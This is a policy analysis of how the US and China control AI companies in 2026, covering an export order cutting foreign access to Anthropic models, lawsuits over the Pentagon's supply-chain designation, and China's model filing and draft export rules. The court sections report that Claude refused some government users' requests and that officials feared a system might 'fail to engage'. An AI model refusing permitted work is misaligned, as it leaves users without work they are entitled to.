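Sanctions law is broader in that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the president's IEEPA powers, and a model's answers arguably fall into that category. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on communications technology fits no better, because its purpose is to keep risky foreign products out of the United States.

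A restriction could face constitutional objections whichever statute the government used. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program, in which an appeals court declined to treat object code as speech because it instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. That decision does not bind other courts.

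Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licensing system for access to models, even if the courts regarded it as a restriction on speech, because such a system gives developers procedural safeguards. A confidential letter that takes effect at once offers few such safeguards. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require a new law from Congress, because under the "major questions" doctrine an agency needs clear authorisation before it decides matters of great economic or political importance.

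These arguments give the government a good legal case for controlling model weights and a plausible one for controlling particular answers. Its case for controlling every foreigner's access to a hosted model is weak under the rules as they stood in June.

### The lawsuit that ended too soon

A court might have tested that case in the summer of 2026. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion's software developers in Canada had lost access to the Anthropic model they were using. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an interim ruling to block its enforcement.

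Legion argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 act and IEEPA, and that models and their answers are informational materials, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried that the government could later do the same to other developers, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

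No judge ruled on these arguments. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, which gave a court very little time to resolve such a new question. A week later, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims. If the department lifts its next order as quickly, it may again avoid having to defend its reading of the law.

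### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the argument by extending the 2018 act to cover remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to do that on 12 January 2026, five months before the Anthropic letter.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulate "remote access" alongside exports, issue licences for it and penalise violations. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an American-controlled item, through the internet or another network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned rules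 but would not need their approval.

The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in the cloud. But the wording is broad enough to cover a hosted model too, since a foreign customer uses weights stored on a distant machine. The bill would also apply to a French engineer in Chicago using a model in Virginia. Its definition includes careless as well as deliberate access, so providers would have good reason to check who their customers are, although the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability.

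The Senate version is much narrower. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, an entry in a bill tracker, describes it as limited to infrastructure as a service (rented computing) and to items on the Commerce Control List. A subscription to Claude is not rented computing in that sense, and model weights no longer have their own entry on the list, so the Senate version would probably not have authorised the June order. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* considers the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow even for chips and recommends expanding it.

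After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) described it as awaiting action there. It had not become law when BIS issued its November rule on overseas data centres.

Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little need to pass it. The bill alone is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and a House vote in 2026 cannot show what Congress meant in 2018. It is more convincing alongside BIS's long-standing view that cloud services are not exports.

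### Two courts on supply-chain risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has led to court decisions, whereas the export order did not. The decisions concern the government's power as a customer, so they do not authorise anyone to cut off a private user, but they help determine how much pressure officials can put on a developer that will not accept their terms. Hegseth, the Secretary of War, acted under two statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently, and the cases under each statute went to different courts.

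| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or efforts to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or efforts to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
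| Effect | Permanent injunction | Designation remains in force |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's evidence thin in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Its whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. Officials at first argued that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery, but they dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they did not trust Anthropic, largely because of its public criticism.

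Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the statute concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also skipped safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company. Lin still accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

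A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of the law when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Katsas reasoned that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's motive. He cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

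The judges relied on different facts about the same product. Lin emphasised that in Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were only contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The refusals in her record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to resolve them. Katsas focused on the stage before delivery, and his court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

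That reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and updates them regularly. National Law Review suggests that the ruling could cover an online software company that can suspend a customer for not paying, since the company could "deny" the government access. Under such a broad definition, whether a supplier is restricted depends more on the secretary's choice than on how it differs from other suppliers.

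Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. Under a broader reading, she said, a contractor could enforce a lawful restriction in good faith and still be labelled a national security threat.

Katsas has a fair textual point, because Congress wrote "any person" in one statute and "adversary" in the other. He agreed that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under the narrower law. But Henderson's reading gives more weight to the rest of the sentence, and under it the Pentagon could still stop buying from a supplier it considers unreliable. The judges disagreed more directly about retaliation. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them, while the appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic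 refused a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company accused the majority of turning a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The petition also challenges the lack of advance notice and the court's treatment of the evidence of retaliation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports the company's reading with the record of what Congress intended and contrasts that record with the majority's reliance on a dictionary. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court.

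### The Defense Production Act and equity stakes

Unlike an export control, which restricts supply, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders for national defence. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to compel it to supply Claude without its two restrictions. He chose the supply-chain designation instead, and Lin later counted the threat against him because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

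In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report on the training and safety testing of powerful models, in an order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. Requiring a report is a much smaller step than forcing a company to hand over a model on terms it has rejected.

The Trump administration has also gained influence in the technology industry by buying shares. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paid for mostly with grants Intel was already due to receive. It did not get a board seat. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials a shareholder's influence without requiring them to make any finding about exports or security risks, but a 10% owner could not order the company to switch off a model.

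## How does China control its own AI companies and exports?

Chinese companies have needed government approval to offer a chatbot to the public since August 2023, almost three years before the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Officials designed the approval system to control what people in China read, and it does not cover exports. The government relied on older laws and private instructions to control exports until October 2026, when it proposed detailed controls on AI technology.

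### Filing a model

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven central government agencies, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. Companies that use a model only for their own staff are exempt from both requirements.

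The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs review and registration with its provincial offices. A startup that trains its own model must finish it before submitting it for review. The review usually takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. A startup that builds an app on a model another company has already filed only has to register with the local office, which takes two to three months, according to Qian.

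The 2023 measures are relatively abstract, according to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, so most of the detail is in technical standards. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gave developers numerical tests. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and copyright infringement, and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass with a model that declined to discuss Chinese politics or history at all. A national standard with similar tests took effect in November 2025.

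These tests provide little evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network, which is what the classified American test measures. The testing procedure is also less exact than it looks from the numbers. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that people familiar with the process found it "poorly formalized and constantly changing".

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were added in September and October. The totals don't show how many models have passed, because a whole family of models usually appears as one entry. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were both listed under "DeepSeek", and that the registry mostly doesn't show updates. A developer could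 therefore release a much more capable version of a chatbot without any change to the public record.

After a service launches, officials can still require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it.

### Shareholdings and informal instructions

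Private companies register most of China's AI models. Qian examined more than 6,000 registry records and found that state-owned firms play a secondary role, with three models from China Mobile and five from China Telecom. But the state can influence a company without owning much of it. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Investors call this kind of stake a golden share. By comparison, the US government's stake of about 10% in Intel came without a board seat.

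Local governments often invest in AI companies to build a local industry rather than to direct a laboratory's work. Funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025, and Qian describes cities competing to attract AI firms with subsidies.

Officials also give companies unpublished instructions, most clearly about Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with American rules. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The Trump administration then allowed sales of the much better H200, but Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to admit it and companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that China had approved a first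 batch for a few large companies, though the government had published no rule on who qualified.

Chinese developers wanted the H200, and Ding and Dafoe's idea of an externality offers a good explanation for why the policy went against their wishes. Each developer does better with Nvidia's chips, but none bears the full harm to the country if all of them depend on an American supplier. Huawei needs customers because their orders pay for new production and their engineers find faults in its software that it would not find alone, but developers have little reason to do that work if they can buy the H200.

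This policy severely limits Chinese developers' access to chips. Huawei makes so few that many developers who couldn't get an H200 may have had no new chip at all. Renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Indonesia eased the shortage for a while. The American rule of November 2026 closed much of that route, so refusing the H200 now does more harm. But the rule also strengthens the argument for refusal, since Chinese officials can point to a foreign supply that Washington has just cut.

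The security concern may also have been sincere, since members of the US Congress had proposed in 2025 that exported chips should report their location. But that would be a reason to keep H200s out of sensitive systems, not to steer commercial developers away from them. The approval of a first batch suggests that officials were rationing foreign chips to protect demand for Chinese ones, but were unwilling to leave their best laboratories short of chips.

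### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes an earlier use of the catalogue. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, officials added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

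The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the bans include AI that writes malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, high-performance agents for defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licence list includes tools for finding software flaws, advanced agents, some chip designs, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation systems for China's minority languages.

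The most important entry covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture. It applies to any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. The Biden administration used the same computation threshold in its abandoned control on weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so no released Chinese model had used more than about a fifth of the threshold.

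The parameter limit affects Chinese developers much more because of how they save computing power. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each fragment of text, or token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token:

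6 × 95 billion × number of tokens = 10²⁶

Number of tokens ≈ 175 trillion

Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. The newer model would need almost five times as much training text to reach the computation limit, but it is already well over the parameter limit. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and points out that a developer could avoid the parameter limit by building a model slightly below it.

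The top-ten condition is harder to avoid but also harder to apply. It refers to public rankings of general performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or volume of use, but the draft does not specify a ranking body. Ranking by volume of use could cover a cheap, popular model that is far behind the frontier. Akin notes that the ranking at the time of export counts, so a company could sign a contract for an uncontrolled model and need a licence by the time it delivers. However, the condition adjusts as models improve, unlike a threshold based on a fixed number of operations.

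### What counts as an export

The Ministry of Commerce told journalists that the controls would apply to different kinds of sale based on whether restricted technology moves out of China, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

Suppose the Brazilian bank wants to use a new Chinese model with three trillion parameters. It can use the model through a website, an app or an API without any export licence, because the ministry does not treat this as exporting the model. If the developer installs the model in the bank's own data centre, the developer needs a licence. If the developer runs the model in its own data centre in Brazil, it can get an "automatic" licence, which the ministry says it will grant almost as soon as the company applies. The developer could also get an automatic licence to publish the weights. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer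 apply to them, and the bank can download them freely.

The American order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' use of two hosted models, whereas the Chinese draft controls the transfer of the model itself but not such use. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* interprets this as strategic, because a foreign customer who uses an API remains dependent on a Chinese provider, while one who has the weights does not. The draft's text is equally consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that a customer who receives only answers has not received the technology. American regulators had long taken the same view of cloud services.

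The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology from people who would attack critical infrastructure. This explanation fits the ban on tools that generate malicious code, but it is less convincing for the large-model entry, since an attacker could use a restricted model through an account with its provider, without needing the weights. The Indian Express also points to items with no obvious misuse, such as software for combining chips from different makers in one training run. Chinese developers use such software to cope with American chip controls, and the most likely reason to restrict it is commercial or strategic.

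The draft's effect on open-weight models depends on how officials use the automatic licence. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville asks whether the licence will be extra paperwork or a new way to control the open-source industry. The ministry's promise of near-immediate approval suggests it will be paperwork. But a developer can publish a model only once, so requiring a licence at that point gives officials their last chance to stop the release. They could later slow approval for particular models with little change to the law.

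### Registration before the list is final

One requirement in the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register any export of the 40 listed technologies with the commerce ministry in advance, and this includes transfers already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

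ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and suggests that officials are collecting data before deciding what to license. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract. This may refer to open-weight releases, which have no buyer to sign a contract, or to code that a company shares with its foreign offices.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December, so the bans and licence requirements were not yet in force. The delay gives developers a reason to publish model weights quickly, because models whose weights are public before the final list appears would be exempt.

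### Foreign buyers and travelling engineers

A company can also take its technology abroad by relocating. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, China's commerce ministry examined the deal, and a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, then forced the companies to reverse it. Under the new registration duty, a similar startup would have to report a foreign takeover beforehand. Once the catalogue is final, officials could refuse the startup an export licence without having to rely on investment law.

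A few weeks after the Manus reversal, the government tightened its rules on Chinese investment abroad, according to Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment*. The same article says Beijing was reportedly restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. The travel limits are known only from press reports, so it is unclear how many employees they cover or who can grant an exception.

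Such limits cover know-how that licences on model weights cannot. They may also push talent away. A founder who has watched the Manus case could reasonably conclude that starting a company in Singapore is safer than moving one there later.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

No Chinese law requires a developer to publish its weights, but the companies have good commercial reasons to do so. ChinaTalk argues that openness won them trust, recognition and users around the world, at the expense of revenue. A foreign bank that would never send its records to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Open release also suits a company without enough chips. DeepSeek could not meet demand for its own service in early 2025, but anyone with spare machines could serve its model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in a 2024 interview that openness was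 part of a company culture that attracts good engineers.

The government supports the open release of AI models. The 2023 measures encourage the sharing of algorithms and computing resources, and Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI in his speech to the 2026 World AI Conference. Official support probably makes it easier for a company to justify giving away an expensive model. It may also improve China's standing with countries that cannot afford to build their own models.

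Still, the companies seem to be guided more by commercial interests than by government wishes. They publish some models and keep others, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, for paying customers. If Chinese developers come to lead the frontier, or find enough chips to serve customers abroad themselves, they will have less reason to give models away, whatever the government prefers. Since October, the government has been preparing to license the open release of models, which it neither started nor ordered.

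### Chinese and American powers compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Formally voluntary, with a classified test of cyber abilities | Mandatory for public services in mainland China, mainly on content |
| Power to withdraw a model | Export letters can cut off foreign users at once, though the legal basis for hosted models is weak | Regulators can suspend a service or block a foreign one, but cannot recall published weights |
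| Published criteria | The framework for frontier models is secret | Content tests and draft export thresholds are public, while much informal guidance is not |
| Court review | Available in practice, though no court has ruled on the June order | Possible for many administrative decisions, but excluded or untested where it matters most |

Chinese developers can learn more from published documents about getting a chatbot approved than American developers can about the White House's framework. They lose this advantage when officials act informally. A company told in a meeting that it should not buy H200s has no document to challenge, and it will need the same officials' approval for its next product.

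Chinese companies can sue government agencies over ordinary licences and penalties, and they sometimes win. No AI developer is publicly known to have sued over a refused filing. For foreign takeovers, however, China's Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final, and lawyers generally take this to rule out an appeal to the courts. Meta and Manus had no way to contest the decision that undid their deal comparable to Anthropic's in the United States, where it could ask two courts to examine the Pentagon's reasons for calling it a security risk and won in one of them.

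## Do controls on AI providers help the United States compete with China?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off banks, hospitals and allied governments, as well as any Chinese intelligence officers who had accounts. Whether that improved the American position against China depends on how the United States intends to use its lead. Denial means keeping the best models from rivals for as long as their capabilities lag, while diffusion means selling American systems widely so that other countries build on them. The Trump administration has pursued both strategies, once through the same department on the same day.

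### Denial and diffusion

The case for denying China access is that even a few months of exclusive use can matter in fields such as cyber attacks. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made the wider argument to a Senate committee the day before the June order. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) described Anthropic's Mythos as a warning about AI-enabled cyber attacks and expected similar moments in biology. He said that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union, and that free enterprise does not require it to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers now.

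Supporters of diffusion think the lasting advantage goes to the country the rest of the world buys from. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summed this up as "Winning the AI race = market share", which AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes and disputes. A ministry that runs its records on an American system trains its staff on it and writes software for it, so switching becomes more expensive each year. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* adds that the rules designed into the first system tend to outlast the first contract. Foreign sales also help pay for the next model. Ding's theory of diffusion supports this argument only indirectly, because it concerns how widely a country uses a technology in its own economy.

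William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls that are too loose let adversaries obtain military capabilities, while controls that are too strict take away sales that a country's own companies need to fund their next products. Overly strict controls also encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, which may be worse at first but are better than nothing. Reinsch says this has already happened with technologies including night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption.

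Reinsch argues that both sides are mistaken. Hawks assume that American technology will always be the best, so keeping it at home does little harm. Those who would export as much as possible overlook how much of it will reach China and Russia through careless sellers or smugglers. He recommends that the United States "run faster" than the competition. That is good advice for a decade of rivalry, but it offers little help to an official who must decide this week about a model that may be able to break into company networks. Running faster also costs money, some of which comes from foreign sales that excessive controls put at risk.

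Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, reject denial more firmly. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), they argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of chip restrictions, and that the restrictions may have driven China to build a cheaper, open alternative and give it away. They also point out that no export list reaches the areas where China leads, such as batteries, power generation and rare earth refining, about 90% of which is done in China. They still want the government to regulate AI at home, and they cite China's filing system as evidence that a country can review models before release without stopping its industry.

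Feith had already answered these objections in general terms. He told the senators that chip controls have worked where they targeted real chokepoints, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, a ratio that could reach 17 by 2027. He denied that controls cause Chinese self-sufficiency, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. He also thought sales inside China were the wrong measure of success, because those sales could help Chinese companies build cloud services that compete with American ones in third countries.

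Feith's point about self-sufficiency is strong. Graylin and Rosenwasser can show that Chinese models improved while the controls were in force, but not that the controls caused the improvement. They also treat Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, the day after the June order, as a response to the order. Training such a model takes far longer than a day, so the order could have affected little more than the release's timing and marketing.

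Nearly all of Feith's evidence is about chips. The case for denying access to models is weaker because a partial substitute becomes available within months. Feith, who favours restriction, also recommended exporting "confidently to allies and trusted partners". Lutnick's order the next day cut off those partners too, so it was too broad even by Feith's standards.

One way to choose between the strategies is to forecast AI progress. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* describes an argument that if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, rivals will find it hard to imitate quickly and the United States should tighten its controls as far as it can enforce them. If progress levels off, the argument favors looser controls. The events of 2026 fit neither case well,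 because progress has been extremely fast but Chinese developers have followed within months. Each month that controls delay China is therefore worth more than it used to be, but controls can gain only a few months.

### How long would the lag have to be?

A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. All of its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that withholding a model avoids 10 units of harm a month until a substitute appears. Meanwhile, it costs 2 units a month because customers and defenders have to work without the model. It also loses American companies 60 units of later sales, because foreign buyers have learned that the service can stop. The net result is:

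(10 − 2) × months of lag − 60

The policy produces a net loss of 12 (48 − 60) if the lag is six months and a net gain of 12 (72 − 60) if it is nine months. It breaks even at 7.5 months (60 ÷ 8).

Published estimates of the lag are mostly below that figure. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities, and the nine-month figure comes from a forecast that assumes the new chip rule and the defences against distillation will hold. If those measures add three months to a six-month lag, the same control on a model goes from harmful to useful in this example. Chip controls that leave China short of computing power therefore make it more worthwhile to withhold a model.

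The break-even point is very sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Illustrative case | Net benefit per month | Later sales lost | Break-even lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 60 | 7.5 months |
| Substitute arrives gradually, so the harm avoided falls steadily from 10 to 0 | 3 on average | 60 | 20 months |
| Buyers mostly forget the cut-off | 8 | 20 | 2.5 months |
| Control covers only suspect accounts, avoiding 6 units and costing 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 months |

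Gradual arrival is probably the most realistic of these assumptions, since Kimi K3 reproduced some but not all of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities within months. The last case, though it looks attractive, requires the provider to recognise the suspect accounts. Anthropic caught the state-sponsored group that misused Claude in 2025 only after its attacks had begun.

The formula should count only the part of the lag that remains when a control begins. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so rivals had been working to match it for two months before the order. The controls then lasted 18 days, or about 0.6 months. If buyers lose confidence as soon as they see a cut-off, however short, the result in the original example becomes 8 × 0.6 − 60, or about −55. Officials could fairly reply that the main benefits of the June order were a better safeguard and Anthropic's promises to cooperate,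 which outlasted the controls and which the formula omits.

Researchers have measured only the lag, and only roughly. Nobody has measured how much harm a month of denial prevents, which would require counting attacks that did not happen. Nobody has measured what users lose each month or how many later sales companies lose, either. Feith and Graylin could agree on the exact length of the lag and still disagree about denial, because Feith expects a rival's access to cause great harm and Graylin expects companies to lose many customers.

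### The cost to cyber defenders

The order also hurts people who protect computer networks. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift it, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the signatories grew from more than 80 to nearly 150 within two days. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Stamos also feared that American developers would eventually stop building models that can do defensive security research.

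To show what defenders stood to lose, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches.

Those figures only partly support the defenders' case. Only about 6% of the reported flaws had been fixed, and Krikorian himself says that too few people are available to sort through reports and write patches. A project with a long list of unfixed flaws loses little if it cannot look for more for 18 days, unless it was also using the model to write fixes. The backlog is also a reason for some caution about access, since an attacker with an equally capable model could find the same flaws. But a well-staffed team like Firefox's can fix bugs as fast as a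 model finds them, so losing access does set back its work.

Foreign defenders waited longest because Lutnick's first concession restored Mythos 5 only to American institutions. This restriction did not serve American security very well, since an intruder who gets into a German supplier may reach its American customers.

Stamos's longer-term fear has only partly come true. Anthropic's new filter made Fable 5 more cautious, much as he predicted, but cybersecurity organisations can now apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Defensive research continues, though independent researchers and small firms may find an application harder to complete than a large bank would.

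### Foreign staff at American companies

American AI companies depend heavily on workers from abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They also cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained in other countries. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals denies most of the laboratories' engineers access to their own models.

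That conclusion goes too far. Many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule does not cover them. Anthropic has not said how many of its employees the June order excluded. Still, locking out even a few employees for two weeks could delay a project if they included the people who knew a particular system best.

Customers that build a controlled model into their internal tools have the same problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that they may make a deemed export whenever a foreign employee or contractor uses one of those tools, even if the software sends the request automatically. A hospital in Texas with programmers from India, for example, would have to trace which of its systems call the model and who can trigger those calls. The provider knows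 even less about who is using the model. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observes that AI companies do not ask for customers' nationality at registration and that customers can disguise their location with commercial software.

The order's effect on recruitment is unknown, but it could matter more than the two lost weeks. The United States has been very good at keeping foreign talent, including most of the Chinese-origin researchers who were there in 2019. A researcher with an offer from a laboratory in London now has to consider that the US government might bar her from the model she was hired to improve. Beijing's reported limits on travel by staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek may push some researchers toward the United States, so the American order may have weakened an advantage that Chinese policy was helping to create.

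### Military reliability

Apart from keeping models from China, a government has reason to control its AI suppliers when its military depends on them. The US military reportedly relied on Claude in the war with Iran, and a supplier that could change or withdraw the model mid-operation would have power over the operation. The memorandum Trump signed in June was meant to prevent this. The concern is greater if an adversary's suppliers cannot refuse their government. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) that China's armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. American commanders would be at a disadvantage if they were unsure whether their own system would respond.

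Krikorian argues that in June the government did to civilian users much what the memorandum forbids companies to do to the military, and that it did so in one evening, with a single decision that needed no outside approval. R Street contends that using export controls selectively against a disfavoured company, without published criteria, discredits them. It also warns that any later administration could use the same power against any company it found inconvenient.

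Arbitrary controls can weaken the suppliers the military needs. A developer that may suddenly lose its foreign customers has less predictable revenue to spend on the next models, which the Pentagon will eventually choose among. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, judged in June that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models.

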